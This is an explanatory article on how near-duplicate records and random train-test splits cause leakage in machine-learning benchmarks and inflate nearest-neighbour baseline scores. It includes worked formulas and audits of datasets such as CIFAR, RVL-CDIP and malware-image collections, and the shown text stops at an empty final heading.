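# Near-duplicate samples and train-test leakage in benchmark datasets, and how they inflate nearest-neighbour baselines

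## Random splits, test scores and the nearest-neighbour classifier

A machine-learning benchmark is a dataset with a fixed task and scoring method, on which researchers compare their models. The score should show how well a model handles data that was not used to build it. Many benchmark datasets, though, contain records that are copies or near-copies of one another. When researchers split such a dataset at random into training and test parts, some test records have a copy or near-copy in the training part, and a model can get those records right by recall. This is one kind of train-test leakage. It inflates the scores of trained models and also of the nearest-neighbour classifier, a very simple program that finds the most similar training record and copies its label. Researchers often use this classifier as a baseline for more complex models.

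### Benchmarks and held-out data

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes benchmarking as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, ranking the models on the test set, and letting their builders compete. Such contests have shaped the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to 2012, when an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. Hardt says more than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships.

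Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, calls the holdout method the simplest way to evaluate a model. The researcher divides a labelled dataset, such as photographs with the name of the object or program files marked harmless or malicious, into a training set and a test set. The model learns from the training set and then predicts the labels of the test set. Its accuracy is the share of test labels it predicts correctly. Researchers usually split the records at random, with about two thirds going to training. A random split ignores how the records are related.

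As Raschka notes, scoring a model on its training data cannot show whether it has memorized that data or learned something general. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* compare a sloped line with a flat one, both fitted to the same points. The sloped line can never do worse on those points, even if they are pure noise, because its slope can be set to zero.

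In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capitals and ten digits from each of 50 writers. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, relate that Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs then used 40 of the writers for training and 10 for testing, in what may have been the first train-test split. Because Bledsoe divided the characters by writer, no writer appeared in both sets. A random split of the 1,800 characters would have put practically every writer in both. Highleyman (1962) reported in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* that it had become popular to estimate a machine's probability of error by the share of fresh patterns it got wrong.

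Most models also have settings that training does not fix, so researchers have to choose them. Choosing the setting that scores best on the test set inflates its test score, because the winner among many variants owes part of its lead to luck on those records. Researchers therefore hold back a third portion of the data, the validation set, to compare variants, and use the test set only for one final measurement. The University of Edinburgh notes mention Greg Park, a contestant on the competition site Kaggle, who knew about this danger and still ended up fitting a public leaderboard. Park reached second place on it, then fell below one of the available baselines when a second test set decided the final ranking.

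Small datasets have too few records to set so many aside for testing, so researchers can use K-fold cross-validation instead. They divide the data into K parts and train the model K times, each time holding out a different part and scoring the model on it, then average the K scores. If K equals the number of records, each test set is a single record, and the method is called leave-one-out. Researchers normally assign records to parts at random, so cross-validation is a series of random splits and has the same problems.

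### What a test score estimates

Nobody cares about the particular records in a test set. ImageNet's 100,000 test images matter only as a sample: as lecture slides from mlfoundations (2021) put it, a classifier should at the very least do about as well on new data from the same source. The University of Edinburgh notes make this exact. Suppose that records x with labels y come from some distribution p(x, y), and let L(y, f(x)) be the loss when the model f predicts f(x) and the truth is y. In classification the loss can simply be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then:

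- generalization error = E[L(y, f(x))], the average loss over everything that p could produce;
- test error = (1/M) × Σ L(yₘ, f(xₘ)), the average loss over the M records of the test set.

If f is fixed and the test records are drawn from p, each term of the sum has the generalization error as its expected value, and so does their average, the test error. But f is learned from the training set, so we can treat it as fixed only if the test records are independent of the training records, which depends on how the data are split.

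Even then, a single test score can differ from the true accuracy by chance. On 1,000 independent records, a model whose true accuracy is 90% will score within about one percentage point of that figure two times in three (the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points). With 10,000 records, the standard error drops to 0.3 points.

A random split provides the independence the argument needs if the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that they all come from the same probability distribution and that, once that distribution is known, no record gives information about another. The Edinburgh notes call "identically distributed" a big assumption that is usually wrong, because the world changes and future data come from a different distribution. Duplicate records violate the independence assumption. When a dataset contains several copies of a record,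 a random split often puts some in the training set and others in the test set, so the model is tested on records whose answers were in its training data. The score then combines performance on new records with recall of old ones, and a larger test set from the same source doesn't separate the two.

How much a wrong score matters depends on how it is used. Raschka points out that if a bias shifts every model's accuracy by the same ten points, their ranking doesn't change, even though each accuracy is quite wrong. Hardt goes further and treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they carry over from one dataset to another far better than accuracies do. This is somewhat reassuring only when a bias affects all models about equally, and near-duplicate samples may not affect them equally.

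### Copying the closest label

Nearest-neighbour rules go back to Fix and Hodges, whom Wilson (1972) credits with suggesting them in 1952. The simplest version, 1-NN, works like this:

1. Choose a representation, that is, a way to turn every record into a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the count of each word in a text.
2. Choose a distance between two such lists. A common choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
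3. For a given test record, compute the distance to every training record and find the smallest.
4. Copy the label of that closest training record.

The nearest-neighbour classifier has no training in the usual sense. As Fogarty describes it in *First Nearest Neighbor Classification on Frey and Slate's Letter Recognition Problem*, the method keeps the entire training set and does all its computation when a test record arrives.

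In this example, we know the kind, cap width and stem height of five mushrooms. A sixth mushroom, of unknown kind, has a cap 5 cm wide and a stem 4 cm tall.

| Training record | Cap width (cm) | Stem height (cm) | Label | Distance to the sixth mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | edible | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 | poisonous | 2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | poisonous | 3 |
| D | 1 | 4 | edible | 4 |
| E | 2 | 8 | edible | 5 |

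The distance to E, for instance, is √((5 − 2)² + (4 − 8)²) = √25 = 5. A is the closest, so 1-NN predicts "edible".

The k-NN rule replaces the single neighbour with a vote. In the two-class form that Tomek (1976) gives, the classifier finds the k nearest training records and assigns their majority label, with k odd to avoid ties. With k = 3, mushrooms A, B and C vote, and the answer changes to "poisonous" by two to one. With k = 5, all five training mushrooms vote, and the answer changes back to "edible". It would be the same for any mushroom, since three of the five are edible.

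The representation can also change the answer. If the stem height is written in millimetres and the cap is left in centimetres, A moves to a distance of 10 while B stays at 2, and 1-NN now predicts "poisonous" from the same measurements. Such choices also affect results on real data. Hardt and Recht reproduce a 1999 leaderboard for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. On that leaderboard, k-NN had a test error of 5.0% with plain Euclidean distance, 2.4% when the digits were straightened first, and 1.1% with a "tangent distance" that discounts small shifts and rotations. A plain linear classifier had an error of 12.0%, and the best entry, built from neural networks, had 0.7%.

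So nearest-neighbour classification can be a strong method even when the training set contains no copies of test samples. Theory also supports this. Tomek cites the result that, with a very large training set, the expected error of k-NN is at most twice the lowest error any classifier could reach.

When 1-NN classifies its own training set, the closest record to each mushroom is itself, at distance zero, so all five answers are right. 1-NN always scores 100% on its training data, provided that no two identical records carry different labels. 3-NN has no such guarantee. It gets A wrong, because B and C outvote A's own label. Leave-one-out testing removes each mushroom in turn and classifies it from the other four. A then receives B's label and B receives A's, both wrong, while C, D and E come out right, for a score of 60%. If every mushroom is entered in the table twice, the leave-one-out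 score returns to 100%, because removing a test record leaves its copy, with the correct label, in the training set.

### Baselines

A baseline is a simple method that researchers run for comparison with the one they are studying. The University of Edinburgh notes advise starting with the simplest possible algorithm, such as one that predicts the same value every time. If an elaborate model cannot beat that on new data, the problem may be too hard or the code may have a bug. The notes also recommend stronger baselines, since there is little point in using a neural network where linear regression does better.

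1-NN is a good strong baseline because it shows how well plain look-up performs. Fogarty ran it for that purpose on a letter-recognition benchmark after its creators, Frey and Slate, said it would be interesting to see how other approaches performed. Hardt and Recht report that a 1-NN baseline had an error rate of 47.5% on Highleyman's characters, compared with about 97% for random guessing among the 36 characters. John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart reduced the error to 31.7% with edge detectors and a piecewise linear model. The gap of about 16 points supports their more complex method, as long as the baseline's score came from similarity between distinct samples. Copies of training samples in the test set would also raise that score, and could narrow the gap without any change in the merits of the two methods.

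### Leakage in general

Later work cites the definition of leakage given by Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2012) in *Leakage in data mining*. They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target (whatever the model has to predict) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". They wrote the paper partly because earlier accounts were too narrow to cover cases where the i.i.d. assumption fails. Their main safeguard is what they call a learn-predict separation.

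Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, summarizes their division of leakage according to whether a feature or a training example is illegitimate. If a model predicts a diagnosis from a patient file that lists the drug for that disease, the drug is an illegitimate feature. A training record that duplicates a test record is an illegitimate example, even though none of its individual features may look suspicious.

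This definition depends heavily on the word "legitimately". *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) maintains that the literature still lacks a formal definition and offers an informal one, in which leakage occurs when a model trains on information that should not be available during training and this alters the evaluation. The word "should" raises the same difficulty as "legitimately". *Don't Push the Button!* adds that leakage may not be critical if the sole aim is to do well on the data in hand. Kaufman and colleagues have the modeller state the goal explicitly, which seems better, because whether a piece of information is out of bounds depends on the situation the score is meant to represent.

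Leakage is common. Roth cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. But some kinds of leakage inflate scores much more than others. Computing feature scales from all the data instead of the training set alone, a mistake textbooks warn against, barely changed scores in Roth's experiments on 2,047 tabular datasets. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) found the same on eight datasets, but also found that copying test rows into the training set clearly raised scores. Duplicates raised scores in Roth's experiments too, by an amount that depended on the model. With 10% duplication, the effect was largest for decision trees and second largest for k-NN among the six algorithms.

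## What counts as a near-duplicate

Two records are exact duplicates if they are identical in the form the model receives them. They are near-duplicates if they are so similar, by a stated measure and threshold, that one's label nearly determines the other's. Same-source records differ but come from the same patient, recording, device or document. The leak rate is the share of test records that have a near-duplicate in the training set, so it depends on how a researcher defines these categories.

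### From copies to relatives

The simplest case is a record collected twice. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* describes a crawl of 30 million web documents, 5.3 million of which fell into clusters containing only identical copies.

In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) found the closest training image for each test image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An annotator sorted the closest pairs into four categories: exact duplicates, near-duplicates (altered copies of the same camera shot, with shifted colours or a different scale, for example), "very similar" images whose difference shows only at second glance, and different images. In CIFAR-100, 891 of the 10,000 test images had a counterpart in one of the first three categories, and in CIFAR-10, 286 did. The better-known figures of 10% for CIFAR-100 and 3.3% for CIFAR-10 also count duplicates within the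 test set. A search for identical pixels would have found nothing in CIFAR-10, because it had no exact duplicates.

Researchers also make copies themselves. Augmentation adds flipped, cropped or recoloured versions of images, and oversampling repeats the records of a rare class until it is as large as the others. Both are ordinary techniques when applied only to the training set. But if a researcher repeats each of 50 scans of a rare disease ten times and then splits the resulting 500 at random, almost every test scan will have a copy in the training set.

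Text can be a near-duplicate even when the wording differs. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, studied three sets of factual questions, none with exact duplicates. They sampled 1,000 test questions from each and found that between 27.5% and 33.6% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appeared in training with "does" in place of "plays". Of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. Five took real understanding to recognise, such as two questions about a North Sea island, one mentioning two saints who lived there and the other a folk-rock band with the island's name.

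Records that use the same template share a structure but differ in what people fill in. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, found such records in FUNSD, a set of scanned forms. For example, several patients had completed the same hospital application. To measure similarity, they divided the number of printed questions two forms share by the number on the longer form, and used 0.7 as the threshold. By that measure, 8 of the 50 test forms had a counterpart in training. In SROIE, a set of scanned receipts, 75% of the test set repeated a training template, and 76 receipts came from one shop.

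Same-source records include adjacent video frames, neighbouring slices of a scan and overlapping stretches of a sensor recording. If a researcher cuts a recording into ten-second windows and starts a new window every second, each window shares nine seconds with the next. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study of tissue images that put different observations of one patient in both the training and test sets, although the study's claim was about new patients.

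They also mention proteins. Members of one protein family are related by descent, so a family with members in both the training and test sets can make it easier to predict what a test protein does, even though nothing has been copied. There is no sharp boundary between this kind of near-duplication and the ordinary similarity that a classifier is supposed to use, so where to draw the line depends only on the purpose of the test.

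### Similarity depends on the representation

*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) compares program files by the names and fixed values they contain, so two files that differ only in comments or spacing count as identical. The creators of the ten code datasets in the study had all taken steps to remove exact copies, but by this measure surplus copies still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of each dataset.

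Broder's measure for text shows how much depends on the details. It first reduces each document to a plain sequence of words, without formatting, punctuation or capitals. It then lists every run of w consecutive words, and defines the resemblance of documents A and B as

r(A, B) = (number of different runs found in both) / (number of different runs found in either).

The phrases "a rose is a rose is a rose" and "a rose is a flower which is a rose" share three of their five distinct words, so their resemblance is 60% when single words are compared (w = 1). It drops to 50% for runs of two words (w = 2), 43% for w = 3 and 12.5% for w = 4. If near-duplicates must have a resemblance of at least 50%, the two phrases qualify for w = 1 and w = 2 but not for longer runs.

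Preprocessing can even make distinct records identical. The sequences a-c-a-b-a and a-b-a-c-a contain exactly the same pairs of neighbouring letters, so a model that receives only the pairs gets the same input twice. In malware benchmarks, some different program files render to identical images. Two scans of one page can differ widely in their pixels yet give nearly the same input to a model that reads only the recognized text. A search for duplicates should therefore compare what the model receives after all preprocessing, since comparing the original files can miss duplicates.

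### Chains of near-duplicates

Near-duplication is not transitive, meaning A can resemble B and B can resemble C without A resembling C. Broder's example is a paper that goes through many versions. Consecutive versions are roughly the same, but version 100 is probably quite far from version 1. Lecture slides from Princeton University give a numerical example, in which 100 documents have the values 1, 1.01, 1.02, up to 1.99, and the threshold is 0.01. Each document is a near-duplicate of the next, but the first and last differ by 0.99, which is 99 times the threshold.

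If A and C are both near-duplicates of B, any split that separates B from either one leaves a near-duplicate pair across the boundary. All three therefore have to stay on one side, even though training on A might help a model little with C. A duplicate group is a set of records connected by chains of near-duplicate pairs. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues built their clusters this way, linking every pair above the threshold and treating each connected set as one cluster. However, a loose threshold can link a large part of a dataset into a single group, which then cannot supply both training and test records.

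Broder also suggests a faster method, which compares each new document with one representative of each existing cluster, possibly just its first member. The clusters then depend on the order of the documents. If B comes first, A and C both join it. If A comes first, B joins A, but C doesn't resemble A and starts a new cluster. A split by cluster can then put B in the training set and C in the test set, even though they are near-duplicates.

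Allamanis's tool assumes that similarity is transitive. Allamanis acknowledges that this "does not generally hold" but found no loss of accuracy, and a manual check of 100 random pairs from each of two datasets found no false matches. These results are weaker evidence for other kinds of data, because in nine of the ten code datasets the median group had only two files, too few to form a chain. Long chains seem much more likely in video, where each frame resembles the next.

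### Hard cases

Whether two invoices on the same printed form are near-duplicates depends on the task. The shared layout can reveal the type of document, but not the amount due. SROIE falls between these cases because its models extract a shop's name and address, which are the same across that shop's receipts, as well as the date and total. When Laatiri and colleagues split the receipts so that no shop appeared in both the training and test sets, the average F1 score, which combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, fell from 94.3 to 85.6. The new test set contained different receipts, so some of the drop may have come from harder ones.

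Two slices of one tumour always have the same label if the task is to name the tumour type. Neighbouring slices usually look alike too, which makes them near-duplicates. Slices from opposite ends of the tumour may look different, in which case a similarity search will miss them, but a model might still pick up features specific to the patient or the scanner. A patient identifier would show that these slices come from the same source, and patient overlap is a known problem in brain-scan datasets. If the task is to decide whether a slice shows any tumour, even neighbouring slices can have different labels at the tumour's edge.

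Two questions are not near-duplicates just because they have the same answer. "Who wrote Hamlet?" and "Who wrote Macbeth?" have the same answer, but someone who has only memorized the answer to the first cannot be sure of the second. Lewis and colleagues count shared answers separately from paraphrased questions. Between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that also occurred in the training set, about twice the share that had a paraphrase there. The models they tested scored 45 points lower on average on test questions that shared only an answer with a training question than on those with a paraphrase in the training set.

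Identical records with different labels are the most awkward case. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, describe leaks along three dimensions that help here:

- Modality is what leaks, either the image alone or the image together with its label or caption.
- Coverage is where it leaks. Intra-dataset leakage occurs between the parts of one dataset, and inter-dataset leakage occurs when test images turn up in another dataset that a model trains on.
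- Degree is how similar the images are. Hard leakage means identical images and soft leakage means nearly identical ones.

They measured the degree of leakage with CLIP, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Hard leakage required a similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists) of at least 0.98, and soft leakage required at least 0.95. These thresholds are strict enough that even the lower one caught only 16% of the copies made by cropping, rotating, recolouring or otherwise altering 5,000 images. Even so, they found intra-dataset leakage in all five datasets where they looked for it. The highest inter-dataset rate was 10.7%, for test images of the OpenImages benchmark that recurred in LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images.

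In ImageNet, 789 of the 50,000 validation images had an identical counterpart in training, and 778 of those counterparts were labelled differently. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 80% on the whole validation set, 100% on the 11 images whose labels agreed, and 29% on the 778 whose labels did not. Leakage can therefore lower a score, and a 1-NN classifier that copied the counterpart's label would get all 778 wrong. These pairs are exact duplicates, or nearly so given the threshold of 0.98, but they fail the label condition for near-duplicates, so it makes sense to count them separately. Their large share may be a side effect of cleaning, since deleting identical images only within each class leaves the copies with conflicting labels.

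### The RVL-CDIP audit

RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying document pages, has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letters, invoices and resumes. The pages come from documents made public through litigation against US tobacco companies. The standard split has 320,000 pages for training and 40,000 each for validation and testing. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, searched the dataset for two kinds of duplicate: copies of one page that differ in scanning noise or distortion, and "template matches", such as the same purchase form filled in for two orders. They count template matches because identifying a document's type depends mostly on layout.

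Larson and Leach look for duplicates in two stages. They first convert every page into a list of numbers with CLIP and keep the ten most similar training pages for each test page. They then match distinctive points in the two images of each candidate pair and compare the recognized text, where long shared passages raise the text score. A pair counts as a duplicate if it has at least 100 matching points and a text similarity of at least 0.2. They rejected perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly, because scanner noise and different entries on a form alter the codes too much.

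They set the thresholds by judging pairs by hand. Of 1,472 clear cases, 403 were true matches, and the method found 82.9% of these with no false matches. They therefore call their duplication rates lower bounds. That seems right, though they tuned the thresholds on the same pairs, so the method could make a few false matches on new pairs.

They found a counterpart in training for 14,076 test pages, or 35.2%. The rate varied enormously by category:

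| Category | Test pages with a training counterpart | Validation pages with a training counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Invoice | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| Resume | 57.6% | 56.1% |
| Letter | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| Handwritten | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| File folder | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| All 16 categories | 35.2% | 35.4% |

Specifications and invoices are standardized documents that an organization produces again and again from the same template, while handwritten pages have no template.

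The close agreement between the last two columns shows why drawing a new random split would not help. If an unlucky division had caused the overlap, the test and validation parts would probably differ by more than 75 pages out of 40,000, which is well within chance. The duplicates are spread throughout the collection, so another random draw of 40,000 test pages would again leave about 35% of them with a counterpart in training. Fixing this requires finding the duplicate pairs. They can then be deleted, or kept together by a group split, which puts all records of one duplicate group on the same side. Larson and Leach therefore go too far when they conclude that no re-partitioning can remove the duplication and that the pairs have to be deleted.

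They also scored models on only the 25,923 test pages without a detected counterpart. The accuracy of models trained on RVL-CDIP fell by 1.8 to 4.2 points. LayoutLMv3, which reads text, layout and image together, went from 94.8% to 93.0%, and a simple classifier based on word counts went from 88.9% to 84.7%. Part of this loss came from wrong labels, which are somewhat more common among the remaining pages. With corrected labels, the loss was 0.9 to 3.1 points.

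Scores could also fall after duplicates are removed because the remaining pages are harder. To check this, Larson and Leach tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP and so could not benefit from duplicates in its training set. Scores for the models that take page images as input changed by at most 1.4 points, mostly upward, which is good evidence that the image classifiers' loss came from removing the duplicates. The evidence is weaker for text classifiers, because two of the four large language models used as controls also lost more than two points.

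### Duplicates among other kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews that documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the text of papers, not their code. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a guide for people who work with image data, gives 329, the figure from a 2022 preprint. A later count of 648 affected papers comes from 41 such reviews, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

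Kapoor and Narayanan derived eight types of leakage from the survey. L1 covers failures to separate training from test data, L2 covers illegitimate features, and L3 covers test sets that do not match the population a claim is about.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 | There is no test set | Scoring a model on its own training records |
| L1.2 | Preprocessing uses training and test data together | Oversampling a rare class before the split |
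| L1.3 | Feature selection uses the test data | Picking the most predictive genes from all patients |
| L1.4 | The dataset contains duplicates | One photograph on both sides of the split |
| L2 | A feature should not be available | Predicting hypertension from blood-pressure drugs |
| L3.1 | Test data predate training data | Training on 2020 to "predict" 2019 |
| L3.2 | Training and test samples are not independent | Tissue images of one patient on both sides |
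| L3.3 | The test set is a biased sample | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

Of these types, L1.2 covers copies from early oversampling, L1.4 covers other copies, and L3.2 covers shared patients or protein families. DataEval extends L1.4 to crops and recompressed images, and describes L3.2 as the same phenomenon at the level of patients or scenes instead of single records. This is sensible, since paraphrases and completed forms don't fit neatly into either type. Under L3.2, however, dependence between training and test data is not leakage if the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence.

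A shortcut tied to the data source differs from a duplicate. Most RVL-CDIP pages bear an identification number stamped on them during the litigation. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of these numbers alone, such as their position, format and nearest numbers in the training set, and it predicted the right category 69% of the time, against about 6% for guessing. Two pages can share this cue without looking alike, so deduplication doesn't remove it. However, pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, possibly because they came from the same file. If so, the number partly identifies records from the same source, which makes the distinction less sharp.

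A leaked feature is a problem within each record. DataEval's example is footage from a targeting system that draws markers on the screen once an operator has found a target. A model can learn to detect the markers. It will then score well on new footage from that system, even if no frame resembles a training frame, but fail when the markers are absent.

Tuning on the test set can cause leakage even when no records overlap. DataEval treats it as a form of leakage outside the eight types and notes that inspecting the dataset cannot detect it. Fresh test records drawn at random from the same collection would expose such tuning, because the earlier choices were not fitted to them. But they would not expose duplicates, because they would have counterparts in training about as often as the old records did.

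## How a random split turns duplicates into a higher score

Under a random split, the leak rate depends on the size of the duplicate groups and the share of records used for training. The resulting increase in score also depends on how much use the model makes of the copies.

### The leak rate

Suppose that each record goes to the test set with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise to the training set. A test record in a duplicate group of m records has m − 1 mates. It has no mate in training only if all of them also land in the test set, which happens with probability p^(m−1). The probability that it leaks is therefore

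1 − p^(m−1).

With the common choice of p = 0.2, this is 0.80 for a pair, 0.96 for a group of three and practically 1 for a group of ten. For a record without duplicates, m is 1 and the formula gives 0. If f(m) is the share of records that belong to groups of size m, the expected leak rate of the whole dataset is

L = Σ f(m) × (1 − p^(m−1)).

Every record that has a duplicate leaks with probability at least 1 − p. So L is at most the share of records with a duplicate, and at least 1 − p times that share. If there is also a validation set, p is the share of records outside the training set. The formula treats every other record in a group as a duplicate, so it can overstate the leak where long chains connect records that don't resemble each other.

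In K-fold cross-validation, the test fraction p is 1/K. A record in a duplicate pair leaks with probability 0.5 with two folds, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. Leave-one-out leaks every duplicate. Researchers often prefer more folds because each model then trains on more data, but more folds also leak more duplicates.

The particular draw hardly matters in a large dataset, as Larson and Leach found for RVL-CDIP. In a separate audit, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined datasets of program files turned into images. For four of them they report both the share of images with an exact copy and the leak rate under random 80/20 splits. Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, give the same two figures for an archive of 23,620 solar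 cells, where duplicates are cells with identical recorded recipes. All five measured rates fall within the range that the formula allows:

| Dataset | Records with a duplicate | Range for L | Measured leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 15.1% | 12.1–15.1% | 14.6% |
| MaleX | 13.3% | 10.6–13.3% | 13.1% |
| MalVis | 15.6% | 12.5–15.6% | 14.2% |
| AndroDex (original programs) | 35.7% | 28.6–35.7% | 32.3% |
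| Perovskite solar cells | 62.3% | 49.8–62.3% | 56.9% |

The solar cells allow a stricter check because Han and Zhou also report 4,024 duplicate groups, the largest with 60 cells. These figures put the expected leak rate between 55.7% and 61.2%, whatever the sizes of the other groups. Ten further random splits gave leak rates of 58.0% to 61.0%.

*E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of data-centre hardware photographs, reports a leak rate of 0.75 for a random split, which is harder to reconcile with the formula. The full collection has 762,129 images in 389,169 groups, and 70% of the groups hold a single image. About 272,000 images, or 36%, therefore have no duplicate, so a random split of the full collection could leak at most 64% of its test images. The 0.75 must describe some other set of images, perhaps the 328,239 labelled ones, but the paper doesn't specify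 which.

The leakage count also depends on the grouping rule. Linking near-duplicates in chains merged 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds into one group, and the formula would have counted nearly all of them as leaked. The rule was changed so that every image in a group must resemble one central image.

### Splitting the score

The accuracy S on the whole test set is a weighted average of the accuracies on leaked and clean test records:

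S = L × a_leaked + (1 − L) × a_clean.

Take a dataset of 10,000 records in which 4,000 records form 2,000 pairs and the other 6,000 have no duplicate. A random split puts 2,000 records in the test set, about 800 of them from pairs. Of these, 640 have their mate in training and 160 have it in the test set. L is therefore 640/2,000, or 0.32. Suppose two methods score as follows:

| Method | 640 leaked records | 1,360 clean records | All 2,000 |
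|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 98% | 60% | 72.2% |
| Trained model | 80% | 68% | 71.8% |

1-NN scores 0.4 points higher than the trained model overall, although it scores eight points lower on the clean records. If the leaked records are otherwise as hard as the clean ones, 1-NN would score 60% without the duplicates and the trained model 68%, so duplicates add 12.2 points to the 1-NN score and 3.8 to the trained model's.

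The methods tie at a leak rate of 0.31, so the number of folds can decide the winner. If the accuracies on leaked and clean records stay the same, cross-validation gives:

| Folds | Leak rate | 1-NN | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 73.7% | 72.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.40 | 75.2% | 72.8% |

The 98% for 1-NN is realistic. For exact duplicates, a_leaked is roughly the rate at which the copies share a label. This is less accurate for near-duplicates, since an unrelated record may be closer. In five of the seven malware datasets that Larson and Leach used to train models, at most 0.15% of near-duplicate pairs had different labels.

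The rates of conflicting pairs were 18.7% in Malimg and 10.5% in MalNet-Tiny, but counting pairs gives large groups a lot of weight. All the conflicting pairs in Malimg come from one group, which has 106 images of one malware family and 800 of another. Those 906 images form about 410,000 pairs but are less than a tenth of the dataset, so the error rate of 1-NN on leaked images would be far below 18.7%.

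A trained model may also memorize its training records. Barz and Denzler found that ResNet-110, an image classifier, had an error rate of 2.9% on the leaked test images of CIFAR-100, against 26.1% on the full test set. Since 891 of the 10,000 test images were leaked, the decomposition gives an error rate of 28.4% on the clean images. The model's error rate was about 25 points lower on the leaked images, but they lowered its total error rate by only 2.3 points. In CIFAR-10, where less than 3% of the test images were leaked, an error rate of zero on those images lowered the total by less than 0.2 points.

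1-NN seems to benefit more from duplicates than trained networks do. On the five malware datasets where accuracy clearly fell after deduplication, 1-NN lost 16.8 to 33.8 points and ResNet-50 lost 3.7 to 10.5.

### When leaked records are easier or harder

The difference between the full score and the clean score, S − a_clean, equals L(a_leaked − a_clean). It is tempting to call this the inflation, but the leaked records may be easier or harder than the clean ones. Let b be the accuracy that the model would reach on the leaked records if it trained without their mates. The inflation is L(a_leaked − b), and

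L(a_leaked − a_clean) = L(a_leaked − b) + L(b − a_clean).

The last term is the difference in difficulty. In the example, suppose that 1-NN would get 75% of the 640 leaked records right without their duplicates in the training set, perhaps because people tend to copy typical, clear images. The inflation is then 0.32 × 23, or 7.4 points, so the simple comparison's 12.2 points is too high. If the duplicates are instead hard cases of a rare disease that someone repeated before the split, that accuracy might be 50%. The inflation is then 15.4 points, and the simple comparison is too low.

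In their malware study, Larson and Leach reweighted the clean images so that each malware family counted as much as it did among the leaked images. On MalNet-Tiny, accuracy was still 20.8 points lower on the clean images than on the leaked ones. The reweighting accounts for differences between families, but leaked images could still be easier than clean images of the same family.

Lobandi and colleagues measured b directly for E-Waste-Bench by training ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier, once without any near-duplicates of the test images and once with them. Of the 9,761 human-labelled test images they scored, 3,588 had a near-duplicate, so L was 0.37. This is lower than 0.75 partly because they drew at most one test image from each group, so a large group counted only once.

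With near-duplicates in training, the model scored 67.6% on the leaked images and 62.4% on the clean ones. Subtracting the clean-image score from the overall score gives an inflation of 1.9 points. When trained without the near-duplicates, the model still scored 67.3% on the same 3,588 leaked images. The near-duplicates therefore inflated the overall score by about 0.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Almost the whole gap arose because the leaked images were easier.

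The copies probably helped so little because the training labels, which came from an AI model, agreed with the human labels on only 66% of the test images. A classifier that copied the label of a near-duplicate would have been right about as often as ConvNeXt-T already was. When Lobandi and colleagues scored the same test images against the AI model's labels, the near-duplicates raised accuracy by 3.0 points, because a copied label then counted as correct even when it was wrong. Duplicates inflate a score only if their training labels match the test labels more often than the model would have been right without them.

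The decomposition also works for predictions of a quantity, with average error in place of accuracy. Han and Zhou built a lookup table that predicts a solar cell's efficiency as the median of its duplicates in the training set, or as the overall training median if it has none. Under a random split, the table's average error was 2.64 percentage points of efficiency, against 3.77 for always predicting the overall median. When they kept duplicates on the same side of the split, both errors were 3.79. The table's entire advantage therefore came from duplicates shared between training and test, even though cells with the same recipe differ in efficiency and the copied values were only approximate.

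### Recognising the recording

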